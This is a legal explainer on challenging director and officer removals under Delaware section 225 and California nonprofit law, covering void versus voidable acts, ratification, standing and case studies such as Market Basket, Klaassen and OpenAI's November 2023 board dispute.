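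The bylaws gave voting membership to any founder's descendant aged 35 or over, and to any descendant's spouse. Anyone eligible became a member automatically by delivering a signed notice in a set form. The board could delay this if a majority of its members doubted the person's family connection and objected within 60 days. The five relatives had used the required wording. The company's lawyer rejected their notices for lacking sworn statements of age and proof of identity, but the bylaws required neither and did not let the lawyer decide. The board had never voted to question anyone's ancestry. Fioravanti held that all five were members.

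The company argued that Terry Begeman, the sibling who relied on the consent, had no standing to defend the other relatives' membership. But anyone entitled to bring a section 225 case can litigate the validity of other people's votes, and Terry was a member. So when a board election depends on a few contested votes, the people who cast them don't have to bring the case themselves.

Section 141(k), as applied to nonstock corporations, let a majority of the voting members remove the directors without cause. Section 228(b) let them do so by written consent, without a meeting, because the charter did not say otherwise. One bylaw entitled directors to a hearing before their removal. Fioravanti explained that such a bylaw cannot obstruct the members' statutory right to act by written consent, because only a charter can restrict that right. In any case, the consent had offered the directors a chance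 to respond.

The relatives had delayed the effective date until June 28, apparently in part because one of their new directors turned 18 that day. Section 228 allowed this because the date was within 60 days. On July 3, four of the old directors met, added two people to the board and voted to end Terry's membership. By then they had been out of office for five days, so Fioravanti did not need to consider whether there was good cause to expel Terry.

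The signers tried to use the same consent to amend the charter. The amendment failed because, under section 242(b)(3), a nonstock corporation's board amends its charter, and members have a vote only if the charter gives them one. The signers included a majority of the incoming board, but they had no authority to act as the board when they signed.

This case moved slowly, unlike Ghatty. The company sued in June 2018, the case went to trial in October 2022, and the court decided it in August 2025. Neither side had pushed for speed, and the pandemic, repeated motions and settlement talks added years. Nobody had held an annual election since 2017, so Fioravanti ordered one and appointed a magistrate to oversee it. Until the new board takes office, anyone claiming to act as the board must keep to ordinary business and cannot amend the charter or bylaws, sell assets or try to dissolve the company.

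### Decisions by someone who was not a director

By the time a court finds that a person never validly held a board seat, the company may have made many decisions with that person's vote. Cancelling all of them would harm lenders, suppliers and others who had no reason to doubt the board. The de facto director doctrine addresses this problem. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director under an apparent but defective election or appointment. In Prickett v. American Steel & Pump (1969), the Court of Chancery distinguished such a person from a de jure director, who holds the seat lawfully.

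A de facto director has no right to keep the seat once someone successfully challenges it. But what that person did as a director generally still binds the company to outsiders who dealt with it in good faith. Insiders who knew about the defect have a much weaker claim to this protection.

Suppose a developer's board approves a contract for computing power by four votes to three, and a court later finds that one of the four was not a director. If the supplier knew nothing of the dispute, it could probably enforce the contract. If the same four had voted to dismiss the chief executive, the company could not claim to be an outsider unaware of the dispute, and the chief executive would have a good argument that the vote had failed.

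The July 3 meeting in *Rainbow Mountain* had consequences only inside the company. The old directors knew about the written consent, and no lender or buyer had relied on their resolution to expel Terry. Fioravanti held that the resolution was "without legal effect".

### What the court will not decide

In a section 225 case, the court decides whether a removal was valid and does not judge whether it was wise. It also leaves out what it calls collateral issues. Under the test in Nazarian v. Sassouni (2025), which Fioravanti quotes, the court considers a question only if answering it would help establish who the directors or officers are, or whether a stockholder vote was valid. Claims of misconduct or breach of fiduciary duty usually fail that test. In Ghatty, Will excluded the two officers' arguments that some of the plaintiffs could not lawfully own their shares under Indian law and that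 someone had broken promises in the shareholders' agreement. Fioravanti likewise declined to decide whether Terry owed the family company money or had a right to live on its land.

But a claim of unfairness can belong in the case if it affects the vote. Ghatty's misleading agenda belonged because it was the reason the removals failed. An accusation that the same directors had overpaid themselves would have needed a separate lawsuit, unless it affected the validity of the vote.

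A dismissed officer may also have a legal claim even if they cannot get the job back. In Lidow v. Superior Court (2012), the California Court of Appeal considered the case of an officer who said a company incorporated in another state had forced him out for reporting possibly harmful or unethical conduct. The court held that California law governs such a claim, even though the internal affairs doctrine normally applies the law of the state of incorporation. An executive at a San Francisco AI company could therefore lose a dispute under Delaware law over who holds the office and still sue for retaliation under California law.

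Section 225 also does not help when everyone agrees who the directors are but the board is deadlocked. Under section 226, a stockholder, or a member of a nonstock corporation, can ask the court to appoint a custodian. If the board is deadlocked, the applicant must show that the division threatens the business with irreparable injury and that the stockholders cannot end it. The custodian's job is normally to keep the company going, not to liquidate it.

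### When the court itself can remove a director

Section 225(a) lets a judge rule on a removal that someone else has made. Section 225(c) lets the court itself remove a director, but only if the director has already been convicted of a felony connected with the director's duties to the company, or a court has already found, in a judgment on the merits, that the director breached the duty of loyalty to it.

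After the conviction or judgment, the corporation, or a stockholder suing on its behalf, must bring a new case to have the director removed. The court has to find that the director did not act in good faith in the conduct that led to the conviction or judgment, and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. Neither carelessness nor an unproven accusation, however serious, is enough. The provision covers directors but not officers.

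The section is most useful when the people who could normally remove a director refuse to do so. If a special class of stock elected a director who later stole from the company, an ordinary stockholder could ask the court to remove the director even if that class still supported them. But using the section requires two lawsuits, which take time, so it offers little help in an emergency. It also does not cover a director who honestly gives the company's mission less weight than an outsider thinks it deserves.

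### California's procedure for charities

California Corporations Code section 5617 provides a fast procedure for disputed elections at charities. A director, a member or anyone who had a right to vote in the election can ask the local superior court to rule on its validity. The court must set a hearing within five days unless there is good cause for a later date. It can decide who holds the seat, rule on who was entitled to vote, or order a new election. The person who sues must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. Delaware's section 225 doesn't require notice to the attorney general, but section 226 requires anyone seeking a custodian for a charity to send the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week.

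Section 5617 mentions elections and appointments of directors, but not removals or officers. A removal can still come before the court if someone else has taken the seat. In *Lake Lindero Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Barone*, members had removed the association's board and elected a new one, and the California Court of Appeal upheld an order confirming the election under a parallel section.

California judges have wider powers to remove a charity's directors than Delaware judges do. Section 5223 of the California Corporations Code lets them remove a director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, even without an earlier conviction or judgment.

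| | Delaware section 225(c) | California section 5223 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for removal | The corporation, or a stockholder or member on its behalf | A director, a group of members (20 is always enough), or the attorney general |
| Earlier judgment needed | Yes | No |
| Grounds | Felony or disloyalty, with bad faith and a threat of irreparable harm | Fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority, or breach of certain duties |
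| Ban on re-election | Not mentioned | Yes, for a period that the court sets |

Neither California section is likely to apply to a Delaware charity. Both cover a "corporation", which section 5046 of the California Corporations Code defines for this purpose as a nonprofit public benefit corporation. That is California's legal form for charities and is unrelated to a Delaware PBC. On that wording, a charity incorporated in Delaware falls outside both sections, even if its offices are in San Francisco.

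In the 2022 California Code, section 709, the equivalent rule for business corporations, expressly covers out-of-state corporations if they held the election or made the appointment in California. Section 5617 has no such wording, which also suggests that the legislature did not mean it to apply as broadly.

Section 709 could apply to OpenAI Group and Anthropic themselves. If the OpenAI Foundation appointed a Group director at a meeting in San Francisco, a Group shareholder could argue that a California court can hear a dispute over the appointment. The judge would still apply Delaware law to decide whether the director validly held office, and a clause in the company's charter or bylaws might require the case to be heard in Delaware.

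California's attorney general takes a broader view of the charity rules. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Foreign Corporations and the Application of California Nonprofit Laws*, the office has said informally that an out-of-state charity with substantially all of its activities in California must follow the state's nonprofit corporation law, including its limits on who can sit on the board. The office relies on section 6910, which makes out-of-state nonprofits follow general rules for outside companies "except as to matters specifically otherwise provided for" in the nonprofit law. That exception could mean that the whole nonprofit law applies to them, or only that the nonprofit law's specific rules about outside charities override the general rules. The second reading fits the definition in section 5046 better.

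A 1978 California case about a nonprofit with three directors gives the attorney general some support. Quimbee's *American Center for Education, Inc. v. Cavnar* recounts that two directors voted out the third during an argument at the charity's bank, then moved most of its money to an account he could not use. The trial court held his removal invalid, and the other directors appealed. The appeal court wrote, in a passage quoted by the Nonprofit Law Blog, that founders should not be able to avoid California's scrutiny of a charity run there merely by incorporating it elsewhere.

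A Delaware charity would be most likely to face these rules if it did nearly all its work in California and the attorney general accused its directors of abusing its assets. California would then have a strong interest that a court could weigh against the internal affairs doctrine. California would have much less reason to intervene in a dispute about whether a director had received enough votes, and Delaware's Court of Chancery already has a procedure for such disputes.

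## When a flawed removal can be undone

A removal that breaks a company's rules can still stand. Before the Court of Chancery restores someone to a board seat or executive post, it has to decide whether the removal was void or voidable. Nothing the person has said or done since can save a void removal, but the court can leave a voidable one in place because the person waited too long to challenge it, went along with it or treated the other side unfairly. The classification alone can decide the case, since people who lose powerful jobs often negotiate for months before they sue.

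In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014), the Delaware Supreme Court took the distinction between void and voidable acts from *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979). An act is voidable if managers exceeded their authority while acting in the company's interest. Acts are void if they are fraudulent, give away or waste the company's assets, or exceed the company's own legal powers.

An act that follows all the written rules can still fail the fairness test that defeated the removals at Altumind. Jacobs held that such an act is voidable. An act that breaks the written rules may be void or voidable, depending on the rule.

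### Missing authority or votes

If the directors of a company with shares vote to remove a fellow director, the removal is probably void, because no document could authorise it. The flaw is easier to repair if the people entitled to remove a director do so but follow the wrong procedure.

In Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems (2007), three independent directors agreed on the morning of a board meeting that the chief executive, Fogel, should be fired. They told him before the meeting began, and he disputed their power to fire him and walked out. The three stayed to interview candidates for a restructuring post. That evening one of them phoned Fogel and, when he would not resign, told him he was fired. The three had enough votes to dismiss him but never cast them as a board. Laster (2026) recounts in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* that the court found no board meeting had taken place, so the company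 had not dismissed him.

In the Demoulas case, a dispute at a supermarket company, three directors hired law and public relations firms for the company without a formal meeting, though they had no authority to do so as individuals. A board committee and later the full board ratified the decisions, and Laster let them stand.

### Missing notice of a special meeting

Directors need notice of a special board meeting, which is called for a particular occasion, but not of a regular one. The reason, which also decided Ghatty, is that a director in the minority might change someone's mind. This reasoning goes back to Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph (1915), in which a director had received no notice of a meeting. A director who attends the meeting or signs a waiver normally gives up the objection to the lack of notice.

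In Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon (1972), a director missed two special meetings. Nobody gave him the notice that the bylaws required for the first meeting, so its decisions were invalid. For the second, the company sent two registered letters, which he refused to accept. The court did not excuse this, since a person cannot avoid notice and then complain of not receiving it. But the second meeting was also invalid, because the chairman had deceived him by saying it would be postponed, and he stayed away because he believed it.

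The courts in Lippman and Schroder called the resulting acts void, but Delaware has not fully settled whether such acts are still void. In Moore Business Forms v. Cordant (1998), a board passed a resolution at a special meeting that one director had not known about, then tried to ratify it at a second meeting. The court refused to allow the ratification, even though that director attended the second meeting. Laster's 2013 trial decision in Klaassen was similar. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When Actions Are Void* summarises it as holding that decisions are void if the meeting broke the bylaws or charter, and voidable if the only complaint is unfairness. On appeal, Jacobs declined to approve or disapprove that rule.

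By 2026 Laster had changed his terms, writing in Demoulas that the acts in Lippman and Schroder would now count as voidable. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Moelis reserved "void" for things a company had no lawful way to do. Laster's view fits that rule because a board can nearly always call the meeting again with proper notice. But the Supreme Court has not applied the rule to a missing notice, and a director who received none could cite Moore for the opposite view.

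### Deception and improper purpose

The fairness test comes from Schnell v. Chris-Craft (1971), a case about a stockholder vote. The company's directors moved the annual meeting about a month earlier. The bylaws allowed this, but it left a dissident group too little time to campaign against the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date.

In Coster v. UIP (2023), the same court set out how judges should review a board's interference with stockholders' votes. UIP, a property company, had two owners who each held half the shares and could not agree on directors. Marion Coster, who had inherited her half, asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board then sold new shares to a long-serving employee, which broke the tie and removed her power to block the other owner.

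The court held that directors in this position must show that they faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted for a proper purpose, not to keep their own jobs. Their response must also be reasonable, and it must not coerce stockholders or make it impossible for them to win a vote. UIP's board met the test because the company could have lost business it depended on if a custodian with broad powers were appointed, and because the sale rewarded the employee as the owners had long planned.

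Coster matters most when a board changes who can elect directors, for example by issuing voting shares to a friendly investor. Dismissing a chief executive is ordinarily the board's decision, so courts review it much more leniently, though they will not accept one group of directors deceiving another.

In Bäcker v. Palisades (2021), a founder whom the board had dismissed as chief executive learned that an independent director might resign, which would leave him and his father with two of the three remaining votes. The director resigned the day before a regular board meeting. The founder asked his successor to circulate resolutions for the meeting so that everyone could prepare, although he had no intention of letting them pass. An investor's representative attended, which gave the meeting a quorum, and the founder and his father used the meeting to dismiss the successor and take control.

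The Supreme Court invalidated these decisions. Morris James thought the ruling left unclear whether they were void or voidable, but Laster reads it as making them voidable, which is also what Klaassen implies. He draws three rules from it:

- A lie that leads a director to attend makes the resulting decisions voidable, at a regular or a special meeting.
- Silence about a planned topic is not deception at a regular meeting, because nobody has to circulate an agenda.
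- Leaving an important item out of the notice for a special meeting can be deception.

Judges disagree about whether a director who could have blocked a decision deserves an extra warning. In Adlerstein v. Wertheimer (2002), a chief executive held over 70% of the votes in a company that could not meet its payroll. Without warning him, the other two directors approved a rescue investment that took away his control, and then fired him. The Court of Chancery undid the investment because he could have replaced them first if he had been warned. Laster thinks the ruling was wrong because it gives a chief executive a chance to overrule an independent board, and he regards Adlerstein and three similar decisions as effectively overruled.

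The Delaware Supreme Court has been less dismissive. In a 2016 order in the OptimisCorp case, Chief Justice Strine wrote that the court was reluctant to encourage factions to make "Pearl Harbor-like plans" against colleagues. He left the older decisions standing, and in Bäcker the court later described two of them as cases about deception. It is therefore still unsettled whether any special right to a warning survives, but a board majority that lies about a meeting takes a much greater risk than one that keeps quiet.

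### Klaassen and the cost of going along

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas company that sells software for energy trading, in 1984. Outside investors put in $40 million in 2007 and early 2008. The company forecast revenue of $85 million for 2010 but earned less than $35 million. By 2012 Klaassen was also fighting the investors over the price Allegro would pay to buy back their shares. That September, two directors warned him that his job was at risk.

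By mid-October the four other directors had decided to replace Klaassen with one of themselves, Raymond Hood. They didn't tell Klaassen because they feared what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts, staff and intellectual property. On November 1, before a regular board meeting, Hood emailed him to ask whether Allegro's general counsel could attend to discuss the investors' shares. Hood later admitted that this reason was false. The directors wanted the lawyer there to carry out the dismissal as soon as they had told Klaassen. At the end of the meeting they voted him out, and he abstained.

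Klaassen waited seven months, until June 2013, to sue. He argued that the others had owed him advance notice and had deceived him. Jacobs rejected the first argument because the vote was at a regular meeting. The four had discussed the dismissal on earlier calls, but they took no official action until they voted. The court did not decide whether the false email was wrongful deception. Even if it was, the dismissal was only voidable, and Klaassen had lost the right to challenge it by acquiescence.

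To acquiesce, a person must know their rights and the important facts, and then do nothing for a considerable time, freely behave in a way that recognises the act, or lead others to believe they have approved it. The court looks at conduct, so privately intending to challenge the act does not help. The other side doesn't have to prove it was harmed.

Klaassen offered to help Hood settle in, commented on Hood's employment terms, and negotiated a consulting contract under which he would report to the chief executive. By signing a resolution that removed Hood from the audit committee because Allegro's employees could not sit on it, he formally acknowledged that Hood now ran the company. He complained about his dismissal, including to a major customer, but that did not amount to disputing its validity. The trial court also found that he had delayed unreasonably, a separate defence called laches,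 but the Supreme Court did not need to decide that issue.

Klaassen had more success as a stockholder. Laster, who tried the case, noted that Klaassen held nearly all the common stock and had signed written consents to replace several directors. The court upheld his removal of one director and his election of another, but these changes did not give him back his job. They depended on his votes as a stockholder, which he had not given up by cooperating with his successor.

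### The Market Basket dismissal

The Demoulas case shows how much discretion a board has when its procedure is sound. Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain with 90 stores, over 30,000 employees and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Arthur T. Demoulas began running it in 2008. A previous board fired him in 2014, and a staff walkout and customer boycott nearly bankrupted the business. He and his three sisters then bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned.

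The sisters together held about 61% of the shares and came to feel that Demoulas shut them out. Between 2019 and 2023 they elected three outside directors, who became a majority of the five-member board. These directors asked for budgets, contact with senior managers and a succession plan, and got little. In spring 2025 they heard rumours of another walkout. The three made themselves an executive committee, leaving out a director allied with Demoulas, and suspended Demoulas while a law firm investigated. In September, after mediation failed, they dismissed him without cause. They then brought a section 225 case to confirm the dismissal was valid.

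By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the directors had followed the bylaws. Demoulas argued that they had acted in bad faith for his sisters' benefit, and because this was his defence and counterclaim, he had to prove it. Laster applied the business judgment rule, the courts' usual deference to directors, and asked only whether the decision was rational. To escape the rule, Demoulas had to show that at least two of the three directors were not independent, had been careless or had acted in bad faith. The court would then have required the directors to prove that their decision was entirely fair, and Demoulas would have won because they had not tried to prove this.

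Demoulas could not show it. The three had joined the board over several years, tried to work with him and rationally believed that another boycott would be disastrous. Laster accepted that Demoulas was good at running supermarkets, but a board may consider more than that when it judges a chief executive. In April 2026, Laster ruled that the dismissal was valid.

Two of the failed arguments could arise on any divided board. Demoulas said that the majority had surprised his allies with a list of demands and with a vote to replace the chair. Both happened at regular meetings, where the majority was allowed to keep its plans to itself beforehand. He also complained that the committee had shut out his ally for five months. Laster found the exclusion rational because the majority believed that the ally would pass information to Demoulas. But he warned that an excluded director could have a strong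 claim if a committee took over the board's whole role for long enough, especially after the original reason no longer applied.

### Ratification under sections 204 and 205

The easiest way to fix a flawed vote is to hold a valid one. But a new vote normally takes effect only from the day it is held, which leaves a gap if the company has relied on the old vote in the meantime. When Laster decided Klaassen at trial in 2013, a company could close that gap by ratifying the earlier act if it was voidable, but not if it was void.

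Sections 204 and 205 of the Delaware Code, in force since April 2014, changed this. Section 204 lets a company ratify a void or voidable act if the flaw was a "failure of authorization", meaning a failure to follow the statute, the charter, the bylaws or a company agreement. The board passes a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what went wrong. Stockholders must also approve if the original act needed their vote. After the company completes these steps and notifies stockholders, the law treats the act as valid from its original date. Opponents generally have 120 days to challenge the ratification.

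Section 205 lets the company, a director or a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to validate a defective act, or to reject a ratification the board made under section 204. The judge can consider whether the people involved thought they were following the rules, whether everyone has since treated the act as valid, and who would suffer from either result.

Neither section lets a board validate a transaction that stockholders deliberately rejected. In Nguyen v. View (2017), a founder with a majority of the common stock withdrew his consent to a round of financing, but the company went ahead anyway and the board later tried to ratify it. The Court of Chancery refused to let the board use section 204 to do so. Directors who expel a colleague without authority would face a similar obstacle, because they would need the stockholders to approve the expulsion. Ratification also fixes only a defect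 in authorisation. If a majority tricked a colleague, the unfairness remains, and the safer course is to hold an honest meeting and vote again.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's charity had six directors. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* lists them as the co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the independent members Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three independent members acted against Altman and Brockman, dismissing Altman as chief executive and removing him from the board. According to their statement, which Public Citizen quotes, Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

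Brockman probably lost his board seat too, though this is less clear. OpenAI announced only that he was losing the chair, but it listed just the other four as the remaining directors. Brockman wrote that night that they had told him he was off the board.

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, with a board of D'Angelo and two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

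No court has ruled on whether the removals were valid, so any view of them has to start from the documents. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced testimony about the removals, but the jury was considering Musk's own claims. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed those claims.

### What OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed

OpenAI attached its original charter and its January 2016 bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general. The Economist relied on the same bylaws when it reported on the crisis. The members could have amended them at any time, so the following analysis holds only if the relevant clauses were still in force in November 2023.

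The bylaws make the directors the charity's only members and give the members the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause. Officers are the board's responsibility. With six directors, the rules worked out like this:

| Step | Who decides | Votes needed | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a director by written consent | The members | Four of six | None |
| Dismiss the chief executive at a special meeting | The board | A majority of those present, with at least four present | 48 hours by phone or email, to every director |
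| Dismiss the chief executive by written consent | The board | Every director | None |

The four could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board by signing a paper. Under the bylaws, both men's membership would have ended at the same moment. The four would then have been the entire board, and all four could have signed a second paper dismissing Altman as chief executive and replacing Brockman as chair. Acting in that order, they would not have had to give anyone advance notice.

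The charter, however, states that the corporation "shall not have any members". This contradicts the bylaws, which the charter overrides. Delaware's statute would still treat OpenAI's directors as its members, because they elected the board, so the four probably had the power to remove a director either way. The charter does not let the board, acting as a board, remove a director, so a careful lawyer would have had the four sign as members.

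It matters, then, whether the directors acted in writing or at a meeting, and the public testimony does not settle this. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, describe Toner's account that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. That explains the motive but not how the directors voted.

If the four directors relied on a special meeting that Friday, the notice they gave was open to challenge. Fortune (2023) reported, from a post on X, that Brockman had not known about the meeting. By Brockman's account, Altman received a text the night before asking him to talk at noon, well short of the required 48 hours. Altman joined the call, and under the bylaws a director who attends can't object to the notice unless he came specifically to protest that the meeting was unlawful. Brockman did not attend, so he could still have objected.

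Such a defect would probably have made the decisions voidable, because the four could lawfully have done the same thing without a meeting, or given two days' notice and voted again. Brockman's lawyers would have cited older decisions holding that a special meeting without notice is void. That would have been a respectable argument under the law in 2023, before Moelis reached the Supreme Court.

### Whether the secrecy was unfair

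Even a removal by written consent would have had to pass the fairness test. The four directors had planned it among themselves, and Toner said in a 2024 podcast that they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Allegro's directors gave a similar reason for their silence. The four directors' private conversations were not official acts, and the 2016 bylaws require a notice to give only the date, time and place of a meeting. To show the removal was unfair, Altman and Brockman would have needed evidence of something closer to a lie than secrecy, such as a false reason for the call.

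Lippman rests on the assumption that an absent director might have changed someone's mind, which is guesswork in most cases. Here they would have had unusually good evidence for it, because Sutskever publicly regretted his part three days after the vote. If Brockman had been able to argue his case on the Friday and Sutskever had changed his mind then, the vote would have tied three to three and the removals would have failed.

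The four were in a stronger position on their reasons for the dismissal. As in Demoulas, a court would have asked whether they honestly and rationally believed that they were serving the organisation, in this case a charity. At the 2026 trial, Toner described a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, and said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a former director who had voted for the removal made similar accusations in another recording. Both were defending their own decision, and Altman disputes their accounts. But to win on this ground, he would have had to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they were sincerely mistaken about him.

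### What was left to sue over

Altman and Brockman could each have brought a section 225 case as people who claimed board seats, and Altman also as an officer whose title was in dispute. Any of the four other directors could have sued to have the removals confirmed, as Market Basket's directors did. Employees and investors, who did most to reverse the dismissal, had no right to bring such a case. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into the for-profit subsidiary but was not a member of the charity. Its leverage was practical because, as Fortune pointed out, it could withhold the computing power that OpenAI ran on.

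Once Altman was chief executive again, he had no office left to recover, so a lawsuit already under way would probably have become moot. In Koch v. Stearn (1992), a chief executive persuaded the Court of Chancery that his dismissal was invalid, then resigned while the other side was appealing. The Delaware Supreme Court dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the trial decision so that it would not serve as precedent.

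The board seats were a separate matter, because Altman at first came back without one. If the removals had been void, he and Brockman would have remained directors throughout and could have challenged anything the new board did without them. If they were voidable, Altman's conduct looks a lot like Klaassen's, because he knew the facts, accepted the job from the new board and worked under it until it reappointed him as a director in March 2024. He signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the charity's tax return for 2023, as director, president and chief executive.

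The three directors who left have even less basis for a claim. McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Under the 2016 bylaws a resignation takes effect on delivery, and nobody has to accept it. A court can review whether a resignation was valid, but a former director would need to show something like duress, and pressure from staff and investors is unlikely to qualify. Their departure left nobody on the board with a reason to defend the original removals, though it did not make those removals lawful. The two men who could have challenged the removals had returned to work. By late November 2026 the three-year period that Delaware courts usually apply to such claims had also run out.

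## Who can sue over the board of a nonprofit

A claim to a board seat is separate from a complaint about a charity's assets, and a person who can bring one often can't bring the other. Altman and Brockman never asked a court to restore the OpenAI board seats they lost in November 2023. The lawsuit that put OpenAI's charity on trial came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left its board in 2018. He did not seek to regain his seat, but accused the people running the charity of using it for private profit.

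In a charitable trust claim, the court decides whether the people in charge are using the charity's assets for the purpose for which the charity received them. It does not decide who lawfully holds a board seat. Directors can divert the charity's money or spend it properly whether or not they were validly elected.

Bishop Gassis, whom the Sudan charity removed from its board, made both kinds of claim in one complaint. He disputed his removal and accused the other directors of breaching their duties and misappropriating his name and likeness. Glasscock held a one-day trial on the removal and addressed only that issue in his section 225 opinion.

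In the table, disputes over board seats fall under section 225 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, and claims of misused assets fall under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code. A relator is a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission.

| Person | Disputed seat at a Delaware charity | Misused assets at a California charity |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Can sue | Can sue in the charity's name |
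| Sitting director | Can sue | Can sue |
| Removed director | Can sue to claim the seat | Can continue a suit begun while a director |
| Officer | Can sue only if someone contests their own post | Can sue |
| Attorney general | Not on the statute's list, but can join a case | Can sue |
| Relator | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Donor | Cannot sue | Needs a contractual, property or reversionary interest |
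| Other employees and the public | Cannot sue | Can sue only as relators |

### Members and removed directors in Delaware

The F.M. Kirby Foundation is a Delaware nonstock charity founded in 1931. Under its charter, the members elected the directors and any new members. From 1973 the founder's grandson, Fred Kirby, was the only member left, although the charter required three. He and his three siblings made up the board.

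In 1984 Fred secretly made his wife and four children members. His siblings found out two years later and used their majority on the board to pass a bylaw that made the directors the only members. Fred's family, acting as members, then removed the three siblings from the board and took their seats. Sixteen days later, the siblings sued under section 225.

The removed directors lost their claim to the seats in *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh 1991). The Delaware Supreme Court explained that the charter gave existing members the power to choose new ones, so a bylaw could not give that power to the directors. Fred Kirby's wife and children were therefore valid members, and the members could remove a director for any reason or none.

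The siblings also argued that Fred had never been a valid member, because another member had received no notice of the 1952 meeting that elected him. The records were too incomplete to show whether that man was still a member in 1952. Walsh required clear and convincing evidence to undo an election that everyone had relied on for 37 years, and the siblings' only evidence was that a resignation letter was missing.

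They also complained that Fred had breached his duties by entrenching his own family. Walsh accepted that ousted directors could ask a court to review this, but he limited the review to financial harm or danger to the foundation and its beneficiaries, and personal benefit to Fred or his family. Unfairness to the siblings did not count because Fred owed his duties to the foundation, not to them. The siblings could not show financial harm either, because the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under Fred's management.

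A removed director in Delaware can challenge more than their own removal, but must show that the charity was harmed or that someone profited. For example, a former director of an AI charity would probably fail with a complaint that colleagues had plotted against them, but would have a better case with evidence that those colleagues had sold shares the charity owned to a friend for less than they were worth.

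Fred had clearly broken the charter by serving as the sole member for eleven years, and Walsh thought a court would have ordered him to appoint others if the siblings had sued earlier. By the time they sued, he had filled the places with his own family, so that claim was moot.

Members can also sue to protect their own rights. A member of the Taipei American School Foundation who sued over the loss of his vote on the bylaws did not have to show that the charity had lost money.

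Delaware law is less clear on whether a sitting director can sue over how colleagues use the charity's assets. In Schoon v. Smith (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a stock corporation sue on its behalf, because its stockholders could already do so. That reason is much weaker for a charity, which has no stockholders. If a charity's directors are also its members, a dissenting director could try to sue as a member.

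### The attorney general's supervisory power

People who benefit from a charity are usually too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue for themselves, so the attorney general represents them. In a law review article, Brody traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country, and writes that virtually every state attorney general has it. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the attorney general as ordinarily a necessary party to a suit over how someone runs a charitable trust.

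Section 225 does not list the attorney general among the people who can start a case. In Oberly, the attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit using a power from the common law, not the corporation statute. He supported their argument that Fred was not a valid member and also challenged a share swap that all four siblings, Fred included, had approved as directors.

The foundation owned about 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. A tax rule required the foundation to sell most of them, and in 1985 it exchanged them with Alleghany for about 2.1 million American Express shares. All four directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they stood to gain personally from a price that favoured the company.

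Walsh held that directors in this position must prove the deal was entirely fair to the charity, and the evidence showed that it was. The foundation's lawyer had bargained for more than a month, and the foundation received the market price, although any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount.

The attorney general had asked the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control, an unusual remedy that would not have canceled the swap or removed anyone. The court denied the request because the deal was fair. But in a footnote about worse cases, Walsh wrote that Delaware courts "clearly have the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary" from a charity, especially if the people who elect that person are close allies or are themselves tainted.

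That power looks wider than the one in section 225(c), which requires an earlier conviction or judgment before a court can remove a director. It would matter most at a charity whose directors choose their successors, since an accused director's colleagues decide whether that director stays. But the court in Oberly did not remove anyone, so its decision did not depend on the footnote, and a director facing removal would argue that a court can remove directors only as the statute allows.

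The attorney general can also go to court when a charity has nobody left to run it. After Howard Hughes died, a dispute arose over whether a single trustee or an executive committee should control his medical institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the institute accepted the attorney general's authority to bring the question to court but objected to a fellow plaintiff, Lummis. The attorney general was the only plaintiff in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Brown, 1984), which concerned the same dispute.

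The office also acted in a much smaller case in 2026. Stephen Marks was the sole director of his foundation when he died in 2022, and it had no officers or members. In August 2023 his widow, Mary, gave away about $80,000 of its money without realising that she had no authority to. She held a meeting in March 2024 that elected her director, and later asked the Court of Chancery to treat the election as effective from the date of the gifts.

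The attorney general accepted Mary Marks as a director but objected to backdating her election to before March 31, 2025, when she went to court. Wright (2026), in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, recommended refusing her request altogether. A court can validate a flawed election from the day it took place but cannot move it to an earlier date. Marks was also not among the people who can apply under section 205, which allows defective acts to be repaired. Wright suggested that someone with standing could ask the court to appoint her as a director going forward. She could then ratify the gifts in that role.

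### Sitting directors in California

Many lawyers once thought that only the attorney general could enforce charitable trusts in California. In 1961 the trustees of the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons in Los Angeles voted to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the others, arguing that the college held its assets, worth more than $1.5 million, to train osteopaths.

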